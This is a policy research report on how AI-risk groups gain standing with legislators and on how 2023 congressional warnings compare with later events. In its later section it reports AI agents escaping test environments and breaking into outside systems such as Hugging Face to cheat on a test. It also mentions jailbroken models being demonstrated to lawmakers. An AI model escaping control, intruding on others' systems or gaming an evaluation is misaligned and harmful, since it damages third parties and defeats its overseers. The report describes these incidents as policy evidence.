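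Term limits had a similar effect. States with them had densities about 0.005 lower than comparable states without them, roughly a sixth of the 2011 average. The result held under several statistical methods, including one that compared states before and after the limits took effect. States that spent more on legislative staff also had less multi-client lobbying. One possible reason is that staffers give interest groups other ways to reach legislators, so the groups have less need for a lobbyist who knows the legislators personally.

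The lists show who was registered to represent whom, but not what the lobbyists were paid or whether legislators believed them. Still, the result suggests that new legislators' need for information was not the main influence on which lobbyists clients hired, because density should then have risen.

Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, matched names in directories of legislators and lobbyists from around 1949, 1959, 1973, 1989 and 2009 to find former legislators who had become lobbyists. These former legislators had more clients on average than other lobbyists in every period, and more than twice as many by the end of the 1980s.

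Former legislators' lead over other lobbyists was smaller by 0.09 clients for each extra percentage point of turnover, averaged over the previous ten years. The estimate fell to 0.04 when Strickland left out three states whose registration rules inflate client counts. Turnover fell by 40 points or more in some states. At the higher estimate, a 40-point fall would have given former legislators 3.6 more clients each. Strickland found no relationship between turnover and number of clients among lobbyists who had never been legislators. This is fairly encouraging for AI risk groups that employ no former legislators, because the lobbyists who lost out from high turnover were mainly former legislators.

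The loss was sharpest in states that added legislative staff. Strickland suggests that where there are many staffers, clients can hire a former aide instead of a former legislator whose friends have left, and lobbyists can approach current aides. Congress has many staffers, so its former members may be especially exposed to this loss. A change in party control of the legislature did not detectably change the effect of turnover.

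These results give little reason to expect a large effect in 2027. New members will fill about 25% of House seats, compared with an average of 19% since 2016. By Strickland's estimates, a former legislator would lose between a quarter and half of a client if a six-point rise lasted. However, the 2027 figure reflects only one election, and Congress differs from state legislatures in many ways. The state evidence supports the claim that departures weaken relationships, but lobbyists' networks mostly weakened rather than collapsed.

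### Who gains when people leave

Strickland and Crosson discuss Mooney (2007), who reports that lobbyists in states with term limits complain about having to keep getting to know new legislators and teaching them the same subjects. Mooney also argues that term limits make lobbyists more valuable as sources of information, because new members know less about policy and procedure. Strickland and Crosson suggest that turnover may break particular relationships while making legislators more reliant on lobbyists in general.

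A new office may be quite willing to listen to an AI risk group but have no reason yet to prefer it to anyone else. LegiStorm's *Worst Bosses?* suggests that high staff turnover can make an office more dependent on lobbyists for advice. Demand for advice on AI should also be strong in 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists AI companies and Nvidia among the subjects Democrats plan to investigate, and investigators need people who can explain what they find.

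Other groups can see the same opportunity. Strickland and Crosson note that lobbyists scrambled to meet more than 100 new members of Congress after the 2018 midterms. A well-staffed trade association can visit 100 offices much faster than a charity with two analysts. Some new legislators avoid lobbyists because they consider them corrupt, which might help a research charity if they don't see it as a lobbyist. Others will arrive with ties to the industry or its critics, since AI money went into the 2026 campaigns.

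Turnover can also give a group more reason to lie. In the earlier example based on Sobel's model, a group could gain 10 units from one big lie, and being believed was worth 2 units a year. If 30% of aides leave each year, the average relationship lasts a little over three years, so honesty is worth about 7 units, less than the lie, and the group lies. If 12% leave, the relationship lasts about eight years, honesty is worth about 17 units and the group tells the truth. The temptation is weaker if aides warn their successors, or friends in other offices, about a group that misled them. Turnover may still give a careless group a fresh start every few years, which puts careful groups at a disadvantage because their good records disappear just as quickly.

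### What survives a departure

Written work can outlast the aide who asked for it. A reintroduced bill can keep a paragraph that an outside group supplied, but the new aide may have no idea who wrote it. The group then still influences the bill but has to introduce itself to the office again. A memo with the group's name on it preserves its standing better, provided someone reads it. Zelizer's experiment suggests that colleagues who share an office pass on what they learn from briefings, though a departing aide may not tell them which outside groups were good.

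An organization's name probably helps with strangers too, since staffers in surveys said they trusted think tanks in general. The clients who stayed with their old firms in Raffiee's study are a less reassuring comparison, because they usually still knew someone there, while a group's analyst may know nobody in the office after an aide leaves. An introduction from the departing aide to her successor would help, and the group can ask for one.

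Some contacts become more useful after they leave their jobs. *These incoming members of Congress have been here before* (Heller, 2026) reports that several people elected to Congress in 2026 used to be congressional aides. Few AI risk groups are old enough to have known many of them as aides, but a legislative correspondent who gets good answers from a group now could be running an office by 2032. Aides who become lobbyists could help or hurt a group, since they may vouch for it to former colleagues or use what it taught them on behalf of a chip company.

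Aides who change jobs within Congress matter more in the short run, but ordinary turnover figures count them as losses. Suppose 30% of a group's contacts leave their posts each year, but a third of those take another job in Congress and keep answering its calls. The group then loses 20% of its contacts a year, so out of 100 it still has 64 after two years and 41 after four. Counting every departure as a loss would give 49 and 24. Some of those 41 will have joined the staff of a committee that writes AI bills, and others will be working on unrelated issues such as farm subsidies.

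## What AI risk groups report from briefing legislators

Akash, the Center for AI Policy and ControlAI have each written detailed accounts of their meetings with legislators or staff. Each began with few or no contacts, so their experience helps show whether credibility has to be earned slowly. None had a comparison group, and most of the accounts also ask readers for money or urge them to become advocates, so their counts of meetings are better evidence than their opinions about what the meetings achieved.

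### Two months of cold emails

Akash, who had very little policy experience, went to Washington in May 2023 while working on projects for the Center for AI Safety. Before going, Akash consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Hardly any of those asked had ever spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent person said not to go.

According to Akash and hath, the 50 to 70 meetings came largely from a short mass email to aides who covered technology. The email named the Center and said Akash was helping it respond to a federal consultation on AI accountability. Akash met mostly legislative assistants and correspondents, and a few legislative directors. A few aides also introduced Akash to a total of two members of Congress.

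Akash doubts that the same email would have worked for another subject. ChatGPT was six months old, few offices had made up their minds about AI, and aides wanted someone who could answer basic questions, such as how many companies build the most advanced systems. This fits Hall and Deardorff's subsidy theory well, since half an hour with a stranger who knows the subject can save an aide a week of reading.

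Far fewer offices were ready to act. About one in ten was considering its own AI legislation or a central role in someone else's. Akash counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. Many aides asked for draft legislation, which Akash hadn't brought. The Center's response to the consultation was more than 20 pages long, and Akash later wished it had been much shorter.

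One critic replied that the account never mentioned committees, and that the least powerful offices are the easiest to get into. That is a fair objection to any count of meetings, including the much larger counts that other groups later reported.

Akash also helped draft a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published that May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies. Akash guesses that the statement had more than 100 times the impact of many other projects, and other advocates have since relied on it heavily.

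### 406 meetings and three edited bills

The Center for AI Policy, which is separate from the Center for AI Safety, started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. As a 501(c)(4), it could lobby without limit, and it wanted Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems. In May 2025 its executive director, Green-Lowe, published an appeal for donations that is also the fullest public record of an AI risk group's efforts to lobby Congress.

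By then the group, which averaged about six full-time staff, had held 406 congressional meetings. It also hosted panels on subjects aides already followed, such as AI in music or education, and happy hours where it could meet new aides. Much of the volunteer team left after the group made its first professional hires. The later lobbying team had long Washington experience and included a former legislative director to a Republican congressman and a former technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman. These lobbyists probably brought some of the group's access with them.

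Green-Lowe wrote that the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with its total of 406 meetings over nearly eight quarters, an average of about 53 a quarter, when Congress has 535 members. The statement could still be true if only a few dozen aides handle AI policy, or if it describes the last few months, when the group was fully staffed.

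Three offices accepted the group's edits to their draft bills. The edits included giving a safety office more power and protecting the financial independence of safety officials. This is influence in the strict sense and the best result in any of the accounts, but outsiders can't check it because Green-Lowe followed Washington custom and didn't name the offices. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress, though that Congress passed 274 laws.

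The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help companies that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are. A sponsor gives up little by printing a friendly quotation, so the quotations are weaker evidence of trust than the edits. Several offices also asked the group to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence bill and government funding bills, and it sent them fifteen. These requests are stronger evidence, because an aide who only wanted to be polite would be unlikely to ask for more documents to read.

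Aides also kept asking what other groups thought of the Center's proposals and which part of the public the Center represented. Green-Lowe found that the Center lost credibility when it had no good answer. These offices apparently wanted political information of the kind Hansen describes, as well as an accurate briefing.

In 2024 several donors wrote the group six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, had about $150,000 left, and closed soon after appealing for funds. A former employee later gave a less flattering account than Green-Lowe's, saying the group had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and disagreed internally about its direction. The former employee also said that nobody really knows whether the work had any impact.

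### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI campaigns in several countries to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Britain, it mainly briefs legislators in person and asks them to sign a public statement. García Martínez (2025) describes the first few months of this work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group started with no contacts in Parliament, so it emailed members cold and followed up persistently. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, usually for about 45 minutes. Roughly a third sat in the elected House of Commons (MPs), a third in the unelected House of Lords (peers), and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

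One in three agreed to sign. A public signature is better evidence of support than a polite compliment, because a politician may have to defend it to a journalist or a party whip.

The signatures are weaker evidence that legislators trusted ControlAI itself. García Martínez, a policy adviser, admits to lacking the authority to argue convincingly that AI could cause extinction, and so showed parliamentarians the 2023 statement that Akash had helped to draft. Conversations got easier after they read the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed it. ControlAI was therefore relying on the credibility of people who mostly had no connection with it.

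In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings and the rest were follow-ups. Parliamentarians themselves attended 126 of the first briefings. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The number of supporters then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, after which they began introducing colleagues and the work got easier.

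A comparison by lgonza and a co-author gives later figures. They declare a conflict of interest, since both belong to a volunteer network that works with ControlAI and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 from more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on Parliament. About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

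If each of 160 meetings was with a different person who hadn't yet signed, the meetings produced roughly 78 signatures. The other 47 or so people signed without a briefing or before theirs began. Constituents' emails account for only five to ten of these signatures by lgonza's estimate, so most of the rest probably came through colleagues or other publicity. The share of people who signed after a meeting rose from a third to nearly half in a year. This would be expected if each new signature reassured the next person, though some early refusers may have changed their minds.

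lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of the eight other British campaigns they looked at. Their figure of 94 a year counts peers and members of the devolved legislatures. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster divide almost equally between the two houses, which means about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. Zero Hour, a small climate campaign, has won over 192 MPs in about five and a half years, also about 35 a year. So ControlAI's pace among MPs was good but not exceptional. It is still impressive for a group with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject.

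Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI's input to draft an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September asking the prime minister to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, but the government refused.

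The refusal matters because a British government with a majority largely decides what becomes law. lgonza and the co-author found about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister from late 2024 to late 2025, and at least 530 for the AI industry. They note that the comparison is imperfect because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members. But those members are easier to reach partly because they have less power, and the group seems to have little standing with ministers.

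ControlAI has used a similar approach elsewhere. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes briefing more than 135 Canadian legislators, nearly a third of Parliament, since July 2025 as the group's only staff member in Canada. More than 40 publicly support the group's Canadian statement. Ishual was previously a safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, one of Canada's best-known scientists, which must have helped with introductions. Andrea (2026), also of ControlAI, credits the group's work with leading to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, and invites donors to get in touch in the same post.

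| Campaign | Period | Meetings | Mostly with | Repeat meetings | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | May–June 2023 | 50–70 | Legislative assistants and correspondents | Not counted; follow-up mostly by email | About four strong allies |
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023–May 2025 | 406 | Aides, including committee counsel | About quarterly with main contacts | Edits to three draft bills |
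| ControlAI, UK | September 2024–February 2026 | 150+ | Parliamentarians | About one in fifteen | 100+ signatures, two debates |
| ControlAI, Canada | July 2025–November 2026 | 200+ | Parliamentarians | Up to a third | 40+ public supporters, hearings |
| ControlAI, US | Since mid-2025 | 100+ | Aides and some members | Not published | No count of supporters published |

### Whether plain talk ends the meeting

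Advocates disagree about how much of their worry to reveal. Green-Lowe reports that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talking about mandatory audits led to further meetings with more senior staff and invitations to edit bills.

García Martínez had the opposite experience. When ControlAI first showed its statement to some MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. García Martínez concludes that early feedback from a handful of people is a poor guide. The same caution applies to the blank stares, since Green-Lowe doesn't say how many offices heard the pitch for a pause or who delivered it.

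García Martínez also argues that an advocate who changes the message to suit the listener will lose trust when listeners compare notes. This applies well to Congress, where aides move between offices and regularly talk to each other.

Others advise starting with problems that politicians already worry about, such as deepfakes or children's safety online, and raising catastrophic risk after earning some trust. An aide can check advice on these subjects much sooner than a warning about extinction, so in theory a group should build a track record faster. But staff turnover can waste much of this work, since half of the aides may be gone after two years of help with deepfakes, before the group raises catastrophic risk. Some who remain may also feel that the group concealed its real purpose.

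In 2023, Akash included loss of control in a longer list of dangers but rarely made it the main point. Akash later regretted this and recommended explaining clearly how AI systems could end up pursuing aims their developers never intended. Even so, Akash thought some advocates in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct.

### Country, year or request

The difference between the two groups can't be due to the year alone. Green-Lowe reported the blank stares in May 2025, the same month García Martínez reported that one parliamentarian in three was signing.

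What each group asked for explains much more. ControlAI's British statement mentions extinction but asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which it says the government has already promised. An MP from the governing party could therefore sign it without contradicting party policy. The Center for AI Policy was also open about catastrophic risk, including an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and it did well when it asked for audits. Both groups succeeded when they combined alarming warnings with fairly moderate requests. The Center's failures came when it raised a ban or pause, neither of which was in the statement ControlAI's early supporters signed.

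ControlAI began asking for a ban only after it had won many of these supporters. Some MPs were calling for one by December 2025, and the signatories of the September 2026 letter asked for one outright. At most about three-quarters of the 93 supporters at Westminster signed that letter, and the true share is lower if, as is probable, some signatories were newcomers. This sequence suggests that a modest first request can lead to a larger one, although AI also became much more capable over the same period.

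The country also matters, mainly because it affects whom advocates meet. Nearly all of ControlAI's British briefings were with politicians, who can agree to sign on the spot, whereas an aide in Washington can't. Peers never face re-election, and members of the devolved legislatures don't vote on laws at Westminster, so signing is less risky for both groups than it would be for a member of Congress in a close race.

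ControlAI's American work is the nearest thing to a test of blunt messaging, because the group makes the strongest request to the offices that supposedly won't listen to it. It tells members of Congress and their staff that superintelligence could cause extinction and asks for a worldwide prohibition. According to lgonza and a co-author, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. A blunt message evidently doesn't stop a group from getting meetings, but it is less clear whether the meetings lead to anything. ControlAI advertises its British and Canadian supporters and would probably advertise a good American total too, unless it hasn't yet asked anyone in Congress to sign.

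Timing does help explain changes within the United States. In mid-2025, Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a House hearing at which members discussed the dangers of highly capable AI in terms that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that members of both parties voiced anxieties about AI at a House subcommittee roundtable that April.

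By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department for AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced development. Republicans were also asking hard questions. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that one of OpenAI's tests had set off, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

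An aide who looked blank on hearing the idea in 2024 would at least recognise it now. A typical office may still not support it, since two progressives sponsoring a bill is little evidence of what the other 533 members think. The Center's warning against asking for a ban was probably good advice when Green-Lowe wrote it, but an advocate in 2027 should test it again before relying on it.

A group could settle some of this with an inexpensive experiment. It might propose a ban at the start of a randomly chosen half of its first meetings and audits at the start of the others, provided it supported both, and record how many offices invited it back. If the true rates of return invitations were 20% and 50%, about 40 offices in each half would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ControlAI has already met with more American offices than that.

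### How slow standing can be when access is this fast

All three accounts show that advocates can get meetings with ordinary members and their aides within weeks. Akash filled two months with meetings from one email, and single staff members have since reached a large share of the Canadian Parliament and dozens of congressional offices. A group that says it needs five years to get meetings is probably doing something wrong, at least on AI, where many offices still want someone to explain the subject.

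These accounts are less clear about how advocates gain credibility. More than 100 British parliamentarians took a public position after little or no previous contact with ControlAI. This seems to count against the idea that trust requires repeated accurate dealings, but much of the credibility they relied on predated the campaign. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two best-known scientists on the 2023 statement, had spent decades earning their reputations. ControlAI quickly borrowed that credibility, much as Zelizer's intern borrowed the caucus's.

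Endorsements may make advocates credible only on the claim that the endorsers made. A list of scientists can persuade an MP that the risk of extinction deserves attention, but it doesn't help the MP judge whether a particular clause on data centres would work. The MP has to trust the person explaining the clause or find someone else to check it. García Martínez seems to recognise this, and advises advocates to admit what they don't know and to show that they know their own field in detail.

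The Center for AI Policy's experience comes closer to testing whether repeated dealings build standing. The group returned to many of the same aides, and within two years this led to meetings with senior staff, bill edits and requests for proposals. Standing is usually said to take longer than that to build, though access takes less time. But the group also hired experienced Washington lobbyists during those two years, so we can't tell from its record how much of its standing it earned by being useful and how much its new staff brought with them.

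The British campaign suggests that a group can also build credibility through a growing list of supporters. ControlAI held few follow-up meetings, so most of its individual relationships can't have grown very deep, but each new supporter made the next approach easier. This credibility belongs partly to the coalition, so it should survive the departure of any one adviser or MP, but it is vulnerable to elections. lgonza and the co-author note that the Conservative Environment Network, a caucus that once had more than 130 MPs, fell to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's coalition crosses party lines, which should protect it from a defeat for one party, but it hasn't yet been through a general election.

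### After the Center for AI Policy closed

Green-Lowe warned donors that closing the Center would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. The warning about relationships is very likely true, since an aide who remembers the Center fondly can no longer call it, and anyone still waiting for an answer on one of its fifteen proposals would have had to look elsewhere.

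The second half has less support. ControlAI began its American work in mid-2025, just as the Center was running out of money, and reached more than 90 congressional offices by the following March with about one staff member. If the closure had made aides wary of AI risk groups, reaching that many offices should have been difficult. The Center may even have helped ControlAI by explaining catastrophic risk to aides who had never heard of it. The changed mood in Congress could also explain ControlAI's progress, so the comparison can't show how much the Center's earlier work helped.

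No public account seems to trace what happened to the Center's contacts, but most of them are probably still in the jobs they held when it closed. Suppose it was on good terms with 100 aides at that point. If 30% of aides leave their posts each year, about 59 of the 100 would still be in the same jobs in December 2026. If 12% leave, about 83 would. At the 30% rate, only about one of Akash's four strong allies from 2023 would still be in the same post.

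Whoever employs the Center's former lobbyists may have inherited some of its relationships with aides. The lobbyists had worked in Washington long before joining the Center, and an aide who trusted one of them has no reason to stop because that person changed employers. If the team has scattered, each member has presumably kept a few relationships and let the rest go. The former employee who wrote about the closure also compiled a package of the group's internal documents for any successor. A new group could learn from it which proposals the Center had tried and how it had organised its work, but would still have to build its own relationships with aides.

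## Warnings given to Congress, checked against what happened

An aide deciding whether to believe AI risk groups could check what people with the same worries told Congress in 2023. Three experts testified before a Senate subcommittee that July, and another sent a written statement to a Senate forum in November. Enough has happened since to judge some of their claims right or wrong.

Few of these warnings name both an event and a date, which makes most of them harder to check. The witnesses mostly told senators that something could happen, often without saying when. Such a warning is hard to prove wrong, so even if it comes true, it deserves less credit than a forecast that could have failed.

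### The hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from Yoshua Bengio, from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the ranking member.

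Amodei made the most specific forecast. He told senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already supply part of it. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing knowledge and allow many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

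That window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that its model supplied every missing step, and no large-scale biological attack using AI is publicly known. The lack of attacks doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which was about capability. Whether that capability arrived on time depends on whether a company's inability to rule it out is enough evidence, and one of the two assessments is an awkward check on Amodei's forecast because it came from his own company.

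An aide who relied on the summary by the chairman, Senator Blumenthal, would remember a different forecast from the ones the witnesses gave. Blumenthal told the hearing that witnesses had put some of the worst biological dangers two years away, and possibly less. Later he suggested they all agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades. By July 2025 there had been no AI-made epidemic and no superhuman AI, so Blumenthal's versions had proved wrong, though the witnesses' own forecasts had not. Witnesses can protect themselves a little by putting dates in writing and by correcting friendly senators as promptly as Bengio did.

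Bengio's range for when human-level AI will arrive is so wide that it can't be checked before the 2040s unless that AI arrives first. He also guessed that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. Nobody will ever be able to check that figure, because it compares a future with the regulation to one without it, and only one of them will happen.

### Russell on break-ins, and on the limits of language models

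*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* names behaviours that should get an AI system taken off the market immediately, including copying itself and breaking into other computer systems. It also proposes a "termination obligation", which would require developers to have a proven way to shut down a system and all its copies, and to use it when they detected such behaviour.

Three years later, in July 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. It did this to cheat on the test, without human direction. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped test environments and entered other organizations' systems. These details come from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

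Russell deserves credit for picking the right behaviour to worry about, but not for timing, because he proposed a rule without predicting when anyone would need it. Amodei did better on timing. He told senators that risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away, though perhaps not much more, and the Hugging Face break-in came almost exactly three years after the hearing.

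Russell was also sceptical about the technology. He wrote that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. He explained that language models could not deliberate at length before answering, so they struggled with complex plans, and that they still got multi-digit addition wrong. He warned against treating these weaknesses as a reason to relax, noting that many research groups were trying to overcome them. Fourteen months later, in September 2024, OpenAI released a model that worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered. Russell's doubt about scale is harder to judge, since companies changed their training methods as well as building larger models.

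### From Bourgon to Coxon

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley charity that has worked on controlling advanced AI for many years. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, told Chuck Schumer and three other senators that the AI systems of the day posed no existential threat, but that systems in the near future might, as they became able to carry out complex multi-step tasks with no human involved. The Hugging Face agent did carry out such a task, which supports his prediction about capability but is little evidence either way about extinction.

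Bourgon also thought companies' voluntary commitments were too immature to prevent loss of control in the short term. OpenAI and Anthropic had both made such commitments, and both later had agents escape. His most serious claim was that building smarter-than-human AI before learning to control it would most likely kill everyone. That claim remains open, and if he was right, an office that waits for proof will be too late to act.

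In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security staff a classified briefing on what their new models could do in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic was withholding one of the models, Mythos Preview, from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. Within about three months, the public learned that AI agents from both companies had broken into other people's systems. This warning was confirmed faster than any other in this section, though the companies were mostly reporting what they had already measured.

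*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, another industry insider, quit Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity and posted on 8 September that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, which confirms that they, at least, hold this belief. Nobody can check the claim about extinction until 2030.

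Sceptics have made forecasts too. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told a House roundtable in April 2026 that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, according to Rep. Min's office. In the same answer, Atkinson urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. President Trump went further in September, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. As with the rare disaster in the earlier example, a few years without a catastrophe will do little to settle who is right.

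| Source and date | Claim | Can anyone check it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI will supply all missing steps for biological attacks in two to three years | Partly, through tests of models | Developers could no longer rule out serious help from 2025; no large attack known |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Risks from truly autonomous models come somewhat later than that | Roughly | Agents broke into outside systems after three years |
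| Russell, July 2023 | AI that breaks into other computers is unacceptable and needs a shutdown duty | The behaviour, yes; no date given | Behaviour occurred; no federal shutdown law |
| Russell, July 2023 | Language models can't deliberate at length; scale alone is unlikely to give general intelligence | The limit, yes; the claim about scale, hardly | Limit overcome in 2024; claim about scale open |
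| Bourgon, November 2023 | Near-future systems that do long tasks alone may threaten human existence | The tasks, yes; the threat, not in time | Such systems exist; threat open |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, April 2026 | New models are dangerous in cyberattacks | Yes | Confirmed within months |
| Atkinson, April 2026 | AI is not going to kill us | Only if it is false | Open |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | The belief, yes; the outcome, in 2030 | Some colleagues confirmed the belief; outcome open |

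### How much credit the record earns

The witnesses' record in the table is fairly good, but the table overstates their accuracy. Russell's testimony alone covered bias, manipulation, deepfakes, unemployment, biological weapons, defamation and loss of control, and some warnings on a list that long were bound to come true. Russell also expected substantial job losses in the "medium term", which sets no clear date by which the forecast could be judged wrong. A fair score would use a list of every claim each witness made, including the dull ones, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

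All three witnesses in July 2023 had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, as had the heads of the main AI companies, so an event that makes the statement look wiser reflects well on all of them. The Hugging Face break-in should make an aide take loss of control more seriously. But if, as in the earlier arithmetic, a correct claim raises her trust in a source only to the extent that less reliable sources would have missed it, the break-in gives her much less reason to prefer a risk charity to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive gave the same subcommittee much the same warning, and the company's own models later broke into other organizations' systems.

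### What Congress did with the early warnings

Hawley asked at the 2023 hearing whether Congress would do anything. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general AI safety law, though senators voted in 2025 to drop a proposal to override state AI laws.

Congress produced two large reports in 2024. At least one advocate has complained that they mention existential risk only to dismiss it, which is too harsh on the Senate's report. The four senators who received Bourgon's statement published the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that May. In it, they promised to minimise AI's risks "in the near and long term" and encouraged committees to define artificial general intelligence, work out how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and base policy on the answer. This request for more study may have felt like a dismissal to someone who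 had told the same senators that extinction was the most likely outcome, but a committee staffer who wanted to work on the subject could have used it as permission.

A bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published the House's report in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy welcomed it as a "landmark" and added that Congress still needed to develop appropriate laws. The Center depended on those offices and had reason to be polite, so its praise is weak evidence about the report's contents. Still, it doesn't sound like the reaction of a group whose central concern the House had just mocked. Congress seems to have neglected these warnings in 2024 rather than dismissed them.

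Some members became more worried before any agent escaped. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of jailbroken models, which are models manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. The demonstration included ways to use them in a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, Andy Ogles of Tennessee said Congress was light years behind, and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary". Both had presumably heard about such dangers before. At the House roundtable that month, another Republican, Eli Crane of Arizona, asked the panel whether the AI race might be engineering our own destruction.

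### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on Tuesday 21 July 2026. By Thursday, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Six House members from both parties also proposed compulsory security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit.

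Staff rarely write bills like these in two days, so drafts probably existed already. The shutdown bill resembles Russell's termination obligation from three years earlier, and compulsory outside audits were the Center for AI Policy's main request. Early advocates may therefore have influenced the drafts that existed when the news broke. But kill switches and audits are fairly obvious ideas, and no public record connects either bill to a particular adviser.

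In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped, and called for hearings (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, cited the break-in when they introduced a bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. The title of their announcement, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides), shows how much legislators' vocabulary had changed in two years.

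Coxon's post in September had an even faster effect in the Senate. IAPP reports that people familiar with talks between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune told Semafor his resignation was the main reason for the senators' bipartisan safety bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

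The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found OpenAI the most supportive party, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI safety before the election.

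### The November caucus

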